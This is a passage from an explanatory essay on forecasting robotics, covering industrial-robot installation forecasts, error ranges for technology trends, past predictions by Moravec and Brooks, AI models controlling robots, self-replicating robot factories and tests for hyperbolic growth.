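The total number of robots at work is easier to predict, for much the same reason that Japan's ageing was. IFR's *1.7 million new robots to transform the world´s factories by 2020* (2017) forecast that 3,053,000 robots would be at work at the end of 2020. IFR's *World Robotics 2021* (2021) reported 3.0 million, so the forecast was within about 2%. The forecast of 1.7 million new robots from 2017 to 2020 was about 8% too high, as the actual number was about 1.57 million. The forecast of the total was closer because 1.8 million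 robots were already working when IFR made it, and most of them stayed in use.

Five of the eight longer-range IFR forecasts were too high, but three were too low, even though IFR's members sell robots and might be expected to overestimate consistently. On this evidence, the yearly number of industrial robots is predictable a few years ahead, with errors typically of 10% to 20% and occasionally above 40%.

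Forecasts about new kinds of robot have no such record. According to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian news report, IFR counted humanoid robots for the first time in 2025 and found that companies had sold only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use. Buyers wanted many of these to produce AI training data rather than to do ordinary work. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If both organizations are counting the same thing, sales would have to multiply by 2.8 every year for five years. By comparison, industrial robot installations grew by 19% a year from 2013 to 2018, which IFR called their strongest growth ever. The bank may still be right, since small markets can grow very fast, but there are no past forecast errors to help readers judge how far to trust it.

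### How wide a range should be

Readers can't tell from a single number such as IFR's how wrong the forecast might be. The complexity scientist Doyne Farmer and the economist François Lafond developed a way to calculate the likely error in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They collected cost data on 53 technologies, mostly chemicals, electronics and energy equipment, and modeled each technology's cost as a trend with random changes.

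Suppose the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K. A forecaster estimates the fixed amount from m years of data and uses it to predict the cost τ years ahead. Two things can go wrong:

- New shocks arrive every year and accumulate. After τ years they contribute a variance of K²τ.
- The estimated yearly change is slightly off, with a variance of K²/m. The mistake recurs every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and contributes a variance of K²τ²/m.

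Adding the two gives the variance of the forecast error in logarithms:

variance ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

A hypothetical robot arm costs $20,000, and its price has been falling by about 8% a year for 20 years, with yearly shocks of K = 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance of the error in the logarithm of the price is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.0225 × 15 = 0.3375, so the standard deviation is 0.58. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.14 in either direction. Converted back from logarithms, 95% of actual prices would be within a factor of e^1.14, or about 3.1, of the forecast.

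The middle forecast is a price of about $9,000, and the 95% range runs from about $2,900 to $28,000. The forecast could therefore be off by a factor of about three in either direction even if the trend stays steady, with no singularity or other break. It is still useful, because it implies about a 92% chance that the arm will be cheaper in ten years than it is now.

With the same K and m, the range is a factor of about 1.35 either way for one year ahead and about 6.4 for 20 years ahead. It widens steadily, as Hanson's image of a fog would suggest, and never suddenly becomes infinite. The second term grows faster than the first, so most of the error comes from new shocks at short range, but from not knowing the true trend once τ is larger than m. Someone with five years of data on humanoid robots should therefore be very cautious about a forecast for 2050.

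Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means fitting a trend to the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. Once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, the errors for very different technologies grew with time as the theory predicted. That correlation makes the real range of errors wider than the simple formula suggests. The method also assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones, so it can't give the probability of a singularity. It does show how much error to expect without one, and a single surprise within that range is no evidence that the old pattern has ended.

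The formula can also give a rough range for robot installations, although it was designed for costs. From 2015 to 2025, installations grew by about 9% a year, and K was about 0.125. Extending that trend gives about 850,000 installations in 2029, with a 95% range from roughly 480,000 to 1.5 million. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, forecasts 806,000 for that year, close to the middle of the range. If IFR's future errors were no larger than those in the second table, installations would be between about 560,000 and 950,000. This second range is probably too narrow, because eight overlapping forecasts can't show how large the worst error might be.

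### When robots will learn to do a job

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made some of the best-known forecasts about robots' abilities. He estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match an animal's brain, and extended the trend in computer hardware to see when machines would have it. In his book *Robot* (1999), he expected general-purpose robots comparable to lizards by 2010, mice by 2020, monkeys by 2030 and people by 2040. In *Scientific American* the same year, he wrote that robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish by 2010.

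Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In 1998 he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. A graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 can do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second. These operations are simpler than the instructions he had in mind, but the forecast was close for one made 24 years ahead.

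The household robots Moravec forecast are late. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by 2002, but no machine did the whole list of chores in 2010, and none that does is common in homes in 2026. Moravec also got the order wrong. He expected human-level reasoning to come last, three decades after the simple household robot. But AI systems were writing most of the code at a leading AI company before anyone could buy a robot that reliably took out the rubbish in an ordinary home. Moravec forecast one input accurately, but that was not enough to forecast the ability he thought would follow from it.

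On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year and some "by" a given year. He marked a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. In mid-2026 he went further and declared seven predictions correct or incorrect before their dates arrived. As Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, explained, two of these concerned robots:

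- A robot that physically helps old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, would not arrive before 2028. Brooks said that nobody had shown a robot that could do even one of these tasks again and again.
- Robots that carry a package from a vehicle into a house would not be in use before 2028. Brooks had seen no plausible demonstration.

He also said that no laboratory had shown a robot that could find its way around nearly any American home. In 2018 he had expected such a demonstration no earlier than 2026.

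A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Someone who knew nothing about robots and wrote "never" beside every item would have got all of these predictions right so far, so they don't show whether a forecaster is skilled or just pessimistic. Predictions with a latest date are a better test, and Brooks's results on those are mixed. He correctly expected an American-made rocket to carry people into orbit by 2021, but wrongly expected a second company to do so by 2022 and tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. His predictions for robots and self-driving cars include two with latest dates, neither of which has arrived: a city will clear an area of human drivers by 2031, and dexterous robot hands will be widely available by 2040.

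Brooks also judges his own predictions, and some of his judgments are debatable. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success. But these models are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge would not accept them. He made the test harder for himself on driverless taxis. He originally meant taxis that drive without any human help, but he now accepts services such as Waymo's, in which remote staff can advise the car. Even so, he doesn't expect such services in 50 large American cities before 2028. Waymo operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026.

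Brooks's predictions look more impressive beside what others were saying. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Anyone who planned around Brooks's dates would have lost much less money than someone who planned around Musk's. But sceptics also make mistakes. Brooks did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9, a rocket that had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. That is growth of about 38% a year for a complex machine, and a forecaster who assumed that all hardware spreads slowly would have missed it.

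His newer prediction for humanoid robots is harder to check. He says the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but people may disagree on what counts as pathetic. He could make the prediction testable by specifying a task, speed and failure rate.

Surveys don't rely on one person's forecast. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do various tasks, and 352 replied. Several of the tasks needed a robot body. The median answer was that a machine had an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee within 5.6 years, or by about 2022. The median was 11.8 years, or about 2028, for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets.

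Folding laundry has taken longer. In October 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that took clothes out of a dryer and folded them, but it was much slower than a shop employee. Demonstrations in 2025 still did not meet the survey's standard.

Humanoid robots have improved quickly at running. In April 2025 Beijing held a half-marathon for them alongside one for people. Of the 21 robots that started, six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes, while the fastest man finished in just over an hour. A year later the winning robot, built by the phone maker Honor, steered itself around the course in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes.

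At its average speed, the Honor robot would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than the road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds that Berihu Aregawi set in 2021. The survey's question is technically still open because the robot ran a different distance and in its own lane. But it reached the speed the question asked about roughly two years before the median date.

The researchers therefore had the order of these two tasks wrong as well as the dates, since they thought laundry was about half as far away as the race. A forecaster shouldn't use a single "pace of robotics" to date every skill. But one late task and one early task aren't enough to show that the respondents were badly calibrated, because a median hides wide disagreement and an even chance by 2022 leaves an even chance of a later date.

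The winning time fell by a factor of 3.2 in one year, much more than the factor of 1.35 in the invented robot arm's one-year range. No one could have fitted a trend after the first race, because it was the only data point. Early results in a new contest often improve in large jumps as entrants fix obvious problems, so they are a poor guide to the next result. They are also a poor guide to other skills, since a robot that runs faster than any person may still be unable to fold a shirt.

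### Dates for machines that match people

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted human-level AI within 20 years, writing that machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His forecast covered almost every job a robot might be given, and it was wrong by at least four decades.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, but more than a third of the forecasters predicted human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing, regardless of the decade. If every generation says "about 20 years", the answer is of little help in estimating the actual date.

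Grace discovered that a spreadsheet mistake had produced Armstrong and Sotala's widely repeated finding that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even if the dates had been similar, that would not have proved that the experts lacked skill. Measuring skill requires outcomes, and in 2012 the only known outcomes were that forecasters who gave early dates had been wrong, since the later dates had not yet arrived.

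Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy. They found no tendency for people to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before the end of their own expected lives, in time to save them. The writer Kevin Kelly called this suspected tendency the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Moravec is a counterexample to the law, since he was born in 1948 and would be 91 for most of 2040, the year he gave for human-level robots.

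So there is little support for either dismissing these forecasts as wishful thinking about death or relying on them. Experts' answers even depend on how the question is worded. In Grace's survey, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median for an even chance was 45 years. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their median was 122 years. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second estimate should not have been later. The 77-year gap between answers to nearly the same question gives forecasters good reason to use a very wide range.

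### Robots and jobs

In 2014 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. The organizers had invited some of the 1,896 respondents and others had heard about the project, so they were not a random sample of any profession. Of the respondents, 48% expected more displacement than creation and 52% expected the reverse.

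By 2025 the United States had about 20 million more jobs than in 2014, and the unemployment rate had fallen from about 6% to about 4.5%. The mass displacement of both factory and office workers that most of the 48% had worried about appears not to have happened, at least in that country and decade.

But the question was about jobs that machines displaced and created, which employment totals don't measure. Population growth, interest rates and the pandemic also changed the number of jobs. IFR made a similar mistake in the other direction in its 2016 slides. It pointed out that American carmakers installed 80,000 robots between 2010 and 2015 while adding 230,000 employees. The industry was recovering from the financial crisis, so it might have hired at least as many people without the robots.

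Economists have used IFR's counts to try to separate the effect of robots on employment from other influences. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries over a similar period and found no significant effect on total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. These studies cover an earlier period than the canvass, and their results differ on whether robots reduce total employment, which a judge would need to know to settle the canvass's question.

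If someone had turned the near-even split into a forecast of 48%, it would have scored badly whatever the outcome, with a Brier score of 0.23 or 0.27, about the same as answering "50%". The canvass is better evidence that experts disagreed in 2014 than that robots' effects on work are impossible to predict. A question about the number of welders in American car plants in 2025, for example, would have had a clear answer, and a forecaster could have started from the government's past counts.

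## Whether faster AI progress would carry over to robots

People who expect a singularity in robotics can reply that robot installations hardly grew between 2021 and 2024 because the software was not yet good enough, and that a large enough surge in machine intelligence would change robots too. Whether they are right depends on what is holding robots back. Better AI could improve many existing machines within months if the main obstacle is poor control software, but if it is hands, touch sensors, factories or safety rules, the benefits of better software will be delayed until those obstacles are dealt with.

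Whether faster AI progress carries over to robots can also depend on the trend. A software update can change robots' abilities overnight, but not the number of robots.

### The 100,000-year data gap

AI models learned language from text that people had already put online, but nobody has a comparable store of robot movements. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the parcel-sorting robot maker Ambi Robotics, compared the two kinds of data in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest set of robot data reported at the time held about one year of recordings.

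The first figure is easy to check roughly. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would take about 89,000 years to read them all.

Companies had collected the year's worth of robot data in less than a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be available in 100,000 years. He was arguing that people need a faster way to get the data. He did not mean the figure as a forecast, since he expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually.

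The calculation assumes that the rate of data collection stays the same, but it has already risen. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a robot model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, or about 11 years. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of recordings in about 13 years, or in less than four if it grew elevenfold every year. Two datasets are too few to show which rate is more likely, and both are far smaller than 100,000 years. The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, and nobody knows whether it does.

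Working robots could close the gap quickly if there were enough of them. A million robots running all day would record 100,000 years of experience in about five weeks. The five million industrial robots already in factories could do it in about a week, but Goldberg points out that most repeat a few movements, such as welds, and that their owners save little of the data. A general-purpose robot needs recordings of many tasks, objects and places, and no general-purpose robots exist yet to make them.

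Training data can also come from simulation, which works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because the result depends on friction, small deformations and the exact points of contact. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. This may help explain why humanoid robots learned to run a half-marathon faster than any person while folding laundry remained slow. Online video is plentiful, and YouTube has about 35,000 years of it, but it is hard to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture.

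Goldberg therefore recommends starting with narrow jobs that robots can already do well enough to earn money, using conventional engineering alongside machine learning. The robots collect data as they work, which helps them learn related jobs. Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but the example shows that useful work can produce far more data than staged demonstrations. The method is limited, however, because data from sorting parcels would do little to help a robot wash a person's hair.

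### Touch, falls and reliability

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more videos of people using their hands would not teach humanoid robots dexterity, because the videos don't record touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure were training their robots on such videos. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long and fumbled repeatedly, although she could see as well as before.

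Brooks accepts that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that in each case engineers already knew how to record the right signal and prepare it for a computer. Telephone engineers, for instance, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has comparable methods for recording touch, sending it elsewhere or playing it back.

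One reader objected that sceptics had once made a similar claim about language. They thought a machine could not master words without experience of what the words refer to, yet language models did so from text alone. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that video can't be enough. But the same reader noted that there is no internet-sized collection of dexterous movements to learn from. Brooks also said in the discussion that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras, not against other sensors. If better AI helped engineers design a good artificial skin, his objection would be much weaker.

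Brooks's second concern is safety. Walking humanoids balance by putting a lot of energy into their legs, and when one falls, its legs can hit anything nearby very hard. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks estimates that the energy rises as much. In a simple fall, the energy would be 16 times as great, because the body also drops twice as far. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot and expects no certification for shared spaces until someone designs a safer one. This would delay robots in homes and hospitals. It matters much less in a factory that keeps people out, so it is a weak objection to the idea of robots building robots.

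Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He bases this on his rule of thumb that robot technology needs at least a decade after a laboratory demonstration to become cheap and reliable. The rule is drawn from a period when people did all the engineering, so someone who expects AI to do the engineering has a reason to reject it.

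Reliability is hard because each step of a job is another chance to fail. A robot that gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, finishes the whole job only 36% of the time. For the same reason, modest progress on each step can look sudden. Raising the success rate for each step from 95% to 99% would raise the rate for the whole job from 36% to 82%, so a low score today doesn't imply a long wait for reliable robots.

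### Slow factories and slow institutions

Max More's 1998 argument for a "surge" focuses on limits outside the robot itself. A superintelligence would have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues, and it would need money to change the physical world. More expected a few such machines to make little difference, and to speed up other activities only slightly as they became part of the economy. His evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because firms had to reorganize first.

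Robots need both machinery and chips, so the time it takes to build factories for these gives some idea of the physical delay. Tesla began building its Shanghai car plant in January 2019 and delivered the first cars from it that same year. The chip maker TSMC began building a plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. The difference between the two plants shows that build times depend on what is being built and where.

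A shortage of one part can delay production of a whole robot. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for certain rare-earth magnets used in electric motors, and Musk said this had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. More capable AI might help design a motor that doesn't need these magnets, but someone would still have to test it and equip a factory to make it.

More's argument, which makes an exception for advanced robotics, is strongest while machines depend on people for physical work. If AI systems could control robots well enough to build factories and run experiments, the delay he described would be much shorter.

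### How well general AI models control robots

Engineers now use general AI models to control robots in two main ways. A vision-language-action model, trained on recordings of robots, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A coding agent, a general AI system that writes and runs programs, can write a program to control a robot without any robot training. Coding agents give more direct evidence about whether faster AI progress would carry over to robots, because the same model also writes ordinary software.

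AI models' results on simple robot tasks improved quickly in 2026. *CaP-X* (2026) introduced a test in which AI models write programs for simulated robot arms. On its seven tasks, such as stacking blocks, a system built on models from late 2025 succeeded in 68% of attempts, but it never completed a task that involved fitting a nut. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) later gave Claude Opus 5 only a robot's standard software, some documentation and a few basic tools. It succeeded in 99% of attempts, including every attempt with the nut, compared with 83% for programs written by human experts. The two studies gave their models different tools, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer model.

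Longer tasks are still difficult. In a simulated kitchen, the agent that Chu and colleagues tested completed 28% of the multi-step tasks that were new to trained robot models.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, measured how much physical conditions hold an AI system back. They gave eight coding agents 456 hard simulated tasks, with one attempt at each test. Under realistic conditions, agents could use only the robot's own sensors and usually could not restart after a mistake. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, completed 34% of the tasks. For 391 tasks, they also ran a version that gave the agents exact information about every object and unlimited restarts. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of these, but only 30% of the same tasks under realistic conditions.

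The AI system, the robots and the goals were the same in both versions, so most of the gap comes from what the agent could observe and how often it could retry. Restarts helped GPT-6 Astra more than exact information did. This supports part of More's argument, because even a very capable planner loses much of its advantage when every failed experiment breaks something. GPT-6 Astra also did worse under time pressure. Of 54 tasks involving movement, it solved 23 when the simulation paused while it was thinking and 17 when the simulation kept running.

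The study also contains evidence that AI progress would carry over to robots quickly. The three agents built on the strongest models solved between 24% and 34% of the realistic tests, while none of the other five solved much more than 10%. This suggests that better general AI improves robot control, at least in simulation. The overall success rates would also have been higher on a typical set of tasks, because the researchers left out tasks they judged easy and most of those that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved.

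How well a trained robot model performs depends heavily on what has changed since training. *WLA³* (2026) reports a test on a real two-armed robot. The developers trained their model on six tasks, then moved the objects or changed the lighting and background. *X2Real* (2026) makes a similar comparison in simulated tabletop tasks. *LocoManiLab* (2026) covers humanoid robots that move around and handle objects, including in tasks and places missing from the training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded laundry with a robot for which the company had collected no folding data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model folded T-shirts successfully in 80% of attempts.

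| Test | Setting | What was unfamiliar | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WLA³* | Real robot, six tasks | Position of objects, lighting, background | – | 82% |
| The Decoder, on π0.7 | Real robot arms, folding T-shirts | The robot, for this task | – | 80% |
| *X2Real*, developers' own model | Simulated tabletop | Conditions outside the training data | 54% | 34% |
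| *LocoManiLab*, XR-1 model | Humanoid robot | The task | 80% | 25% |
| *LocoManiLab*, best of 12 models | Humanoid robot | The place | – | 16% |
| Chu and colleagues, coding agent | Simulated kitchen, multi-step tasks | The task, for trained robot models | 26% | 28% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so their scores can't be compared directly. But they suggest that robots cope fairly well with a familiar job in new lighting and badly with a new job or a new room. The two best results also come from the developers themselves. The coding agent did about equally well on both sets of kitchen tasks because it had trained on neither, whereas one trained robot model's success rate fell to 5% on the unfamiliar set.

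Current robot models also do poorly on tasks that require common sense. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that none of the general-purpose robot models it tested succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. On tasks that required physical reasoning, success fell below 20% when something covered or hid the object. Models with quite different designs failed in similar ways, so switching to another current model would not fix the problem.

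More data do seem to help. By its developers' account, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* averaged 57% across tasks in the same simulated kitchen, about 11 percentage points above the previous best, and made its largest gain on unfamiliar multi-step tasks. A commercial partner quoted by Physical Intelligence also says each new version of the company's model has worked better, although the partner still employs people to step in remotely when the robots need help.

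Remote control can also help separate software limits from hardware limits. If a skilled person can do a job by operating the robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough and better software could do the job too. If the person fails, the robot probably needs better hands or sensors. Physical Intelligence says that its model's T-shirt score matched that of experienced operators who were trying the task on that robot for the first time. *RoboDojo* (2026) makes a broader comparison between ten robot models and expert human operators, using the same equipment for 18 real-world tasks. A surge in AI should carry over fastest to jobs that operators can do and current models can't. Forecasters could track how many such jobs there are.

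Real-world tests that include general AI systems are also becoming more standardized. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes common rules for testing five robot models and three general AI agents on four types of robot at several sites. Results from such tests will be better evidence than simulations or company videos.

### Robots that build robots

Better control software could also increase the number of robots, if robots became able to build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how this might happen in three stages.

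1. AI systems direct human workers, for example by telling an inexperienced person how to repair a machine. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers and run the factories that make more robots. With today's physical technology, and AI doing all the planning and design, they estimate that the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
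3. Very small machines build things from tiny components. They think such machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The estimate for the third stage is based on experience curves and comparisons with living things. An experience curve describes how production gets cheaper or faster as total output grows. If the first doubling of a robot fleet took a year and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take about six and a half years instead of ten. Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes, which shows that fast self-replication is physically possible, but not that engineers can build a useful machine that does it.

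The yearly doubling in the second stage matters more for the coming decades. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* later reached a similar estimate using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, such as the steel and electricity a machine maker uses. It estimates that the whole network of industries could double in size in roughly a year if labour were free, even with heavy regulation.

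The world's buildings, machines and other capital are worth roughly three and a half times its yearly output. If people reinvested all of that output and nothing wore out, capital would grow at about 29% a year and double in about 2.4 years. For capital to double in one year, each dollar of it would have to produce about 2.4 times as much as it does now. That is possible, because much of today's capital is housing and many machines stand idle at night, but free labour would have to raise output a great deal, not just save on wages.

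Small differences in the doubling time have large effects on the size of a robot fleet. A fleet of one million robots that can build and maintain more robots would reach about one billion in ten years if it doubled every year, but only 32 million if it doubled every two years. The table shows what happens when one assumption in the yearly case changes.

| Change to the example | Robots after ten years |
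|---|---|
| None: one million robots, doubling every year from the start | 1,024 million |
| The fleet starts with 500,000 robots | 512 million |
| Doubling begins three years late | 128 million |
| Doubling takes two years | 32 million |
| Doubling begins eight years late | 4 million |
| Supplies of one essential part limit growth to 20% a year | 6 million |

The size of the first fleet matters least, since an error of a factor of two in that number is still a factor of two at the end. A fleet that doubles every two years instead of every year goes through five fewer doublings in a decade, which is the same as starting five years late. Over any period, the slower rate reduces the final fleet as much as a delay of half that period.

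For a ten-year forecast, the start date is probably the largest uncertainty. Scientific American contrasts Brooks's view with that of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who in March 2025 called the development of capable humanoid robots "a few-years-away problem". They disagree by more than five years, and neither was talking about robots that can run a whole supply chain, which would presumably come later. Once such robots existed, forecasters would know the start date, and the doubling time would become the main uncertainty. Early production figures would then be very valuable. After two years, a fleet that doubles every year would be twice as large as one that doubles every two years, and that difference should be easy to see.

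The last row of the table shows how a supply problem can invalidate the calculation. If robots could make everything except one type of chip, growth in the production of that chip would eventually limit growth in robot production. A forecaster should therefore ask which essential part is hardest to make, instead of averaging the growth rates of all the parts.

### Metaculus's two dates

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus seem to measure the expected delay between advances in software and advances in robots. One is when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, which can qualify without a robot. A single system must pass a fairly easy test of humanlike conversation, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

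The other question is about the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, score high on a broad knowledge exam, and solve difficult programming problems. It must also be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions when connected to suitable robot hands.

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032, a little over four years later, for the general one. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second.

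That gap is not a reliable estimate of how long robots need to catch up. The second question also has a harder conversation test, so its date could be later even if the robot task were easy. The first date may be late because a laboratory has little reason to run an old video game test under Metaculus's exact rules, even if its AI could pass. The two groups of forecasters may also differ.

The gap between two median dates also need not be the typical gap. Suppose the two systems are equally likely to arrive in 2027 and 2033, in 2028 and 2029, or in 2031 and 2032. The median dates are 2028 and 2032, four years apart, but in two of the three cases the second system arrives only one year after the first. To learn about the delay, Metaculus would have to ask forecasters about it directly.

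Even a direct answer would cover only one task. Assembling a model car takes precise fingers, but not the ability to walk, lift heavy loads or work safely beside a patient. One expensive laboratory robot could meet the requirement, but growth in the number of working robots would still depend on their cost, reliability and how quickly factories could make them.

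## How to test a claim that growth is heading for a singularity

Some singularity claims come with an equation and a date, so people can check them against data long before the date arrives. The best-known example is about world population.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* headed "Doomsday". As Li, Gao and colleagues recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), they fitted a curve to two millennia of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Their equation was

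N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. The authors used published estimates of world population from about the year 1 to 1958, and gave the date an error of plus or minus 5.5 years.

The table compares the equation's figures with the United Nations' current estimates. The UN's figures are for the middle of each year and the equation's are for the start, a difference that matters only in the last two rows.

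| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Equation divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.92 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.12 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 1.55 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 12 |

For 40 years the equation stayed within about 12% of the actual population, which is a good record for a formula with three fitted numbers. Its estimates were too low for most of that time. It then failed quickly, and for early October 2026 it gives well over a trillion people.

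Someone who looked only at population totals would have seen no clear failure of the equation until around 2000, but growth rates could have revealed one about 20 years earlier. According to the equation, population should have been growing by 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.8% by 1980 and 1.3% by 2000.

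Von Foerster and his co-authors probably didn't mean the date literally. Their estimate had an error of 5.5 years either way, which was too large to justify choosing a day, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Nobody expected an infinite number of people either. They joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve, and used the curve to argue for controlling population growth.

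But they were serious about the equation. They argued that people who can communicate work together against nature, so a larger population grows faster. This was a reasonable account of much of history, when more people meant more inventions and more food. It stopped being accurate when people in richer countries began to have fewer children.

### The feedback exponent

The 1960 equation is an example of hyperbolic growth, with its ever-shorter doubling times. A general test for it starts from a simple rule:

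growth per unit of time = a × N^p

Here a is a constant and p is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate:

growth rate = a × N^(p − 1)

If p is 1, the growth rate is the same at every size, and growth is exponential. If p is 2, the growth rate doubles whenever N doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 32 years, the next ones take 16, 8 and 4, and infinitely many doublings take 64 years in total. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the last. If p is above 1, that factor is less than 1, so the total time is finite.

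Solving the rule for p above 1 gives

N = C / (T − t)^(1/(p − 1))

where T is the date of the singularity and C is another constant. In the 1960 equation the power is 0.99, so 1/(p − 1) = 0.99 and p is about 2.01. The growth rate was therefore almost exactly proportional to the size of the population. The economist Michael Kremer found much the same relationship in 1993, using estimates that went back a million years.

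A forecaster can test such a claim by calculating the growth rate over several successive periods and plotting it against size on logarithmic axes. If the amount added each year is proportional to size raised to the power p, the slope of the line is p − 1. A rising line means hyperbolic growth, a flat line means exponential growth, and a falling line means growth slower than exponential. World population since 1970 gives a falling line with p close to 0, which means roughly linear growth. The world has added about 70 to 95 million people each year, regardless of its total population.

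Installations of industrial robots also fail the test, since their slowdown after 2021 came when the yearly number was higher than ever.

This test needs only a single series, whereas Nordhaus's tests look for signs of a singularity across the whole economy. The test can also refute a claim early, because a forecast of a singularity in 2045 with p = 2 implies a growth rate for 2030. But it can't confirm that a singularity will arrive, because a slope above zero describes only the growth so far. Population had a positive slope for centuries without reaching a singularity.

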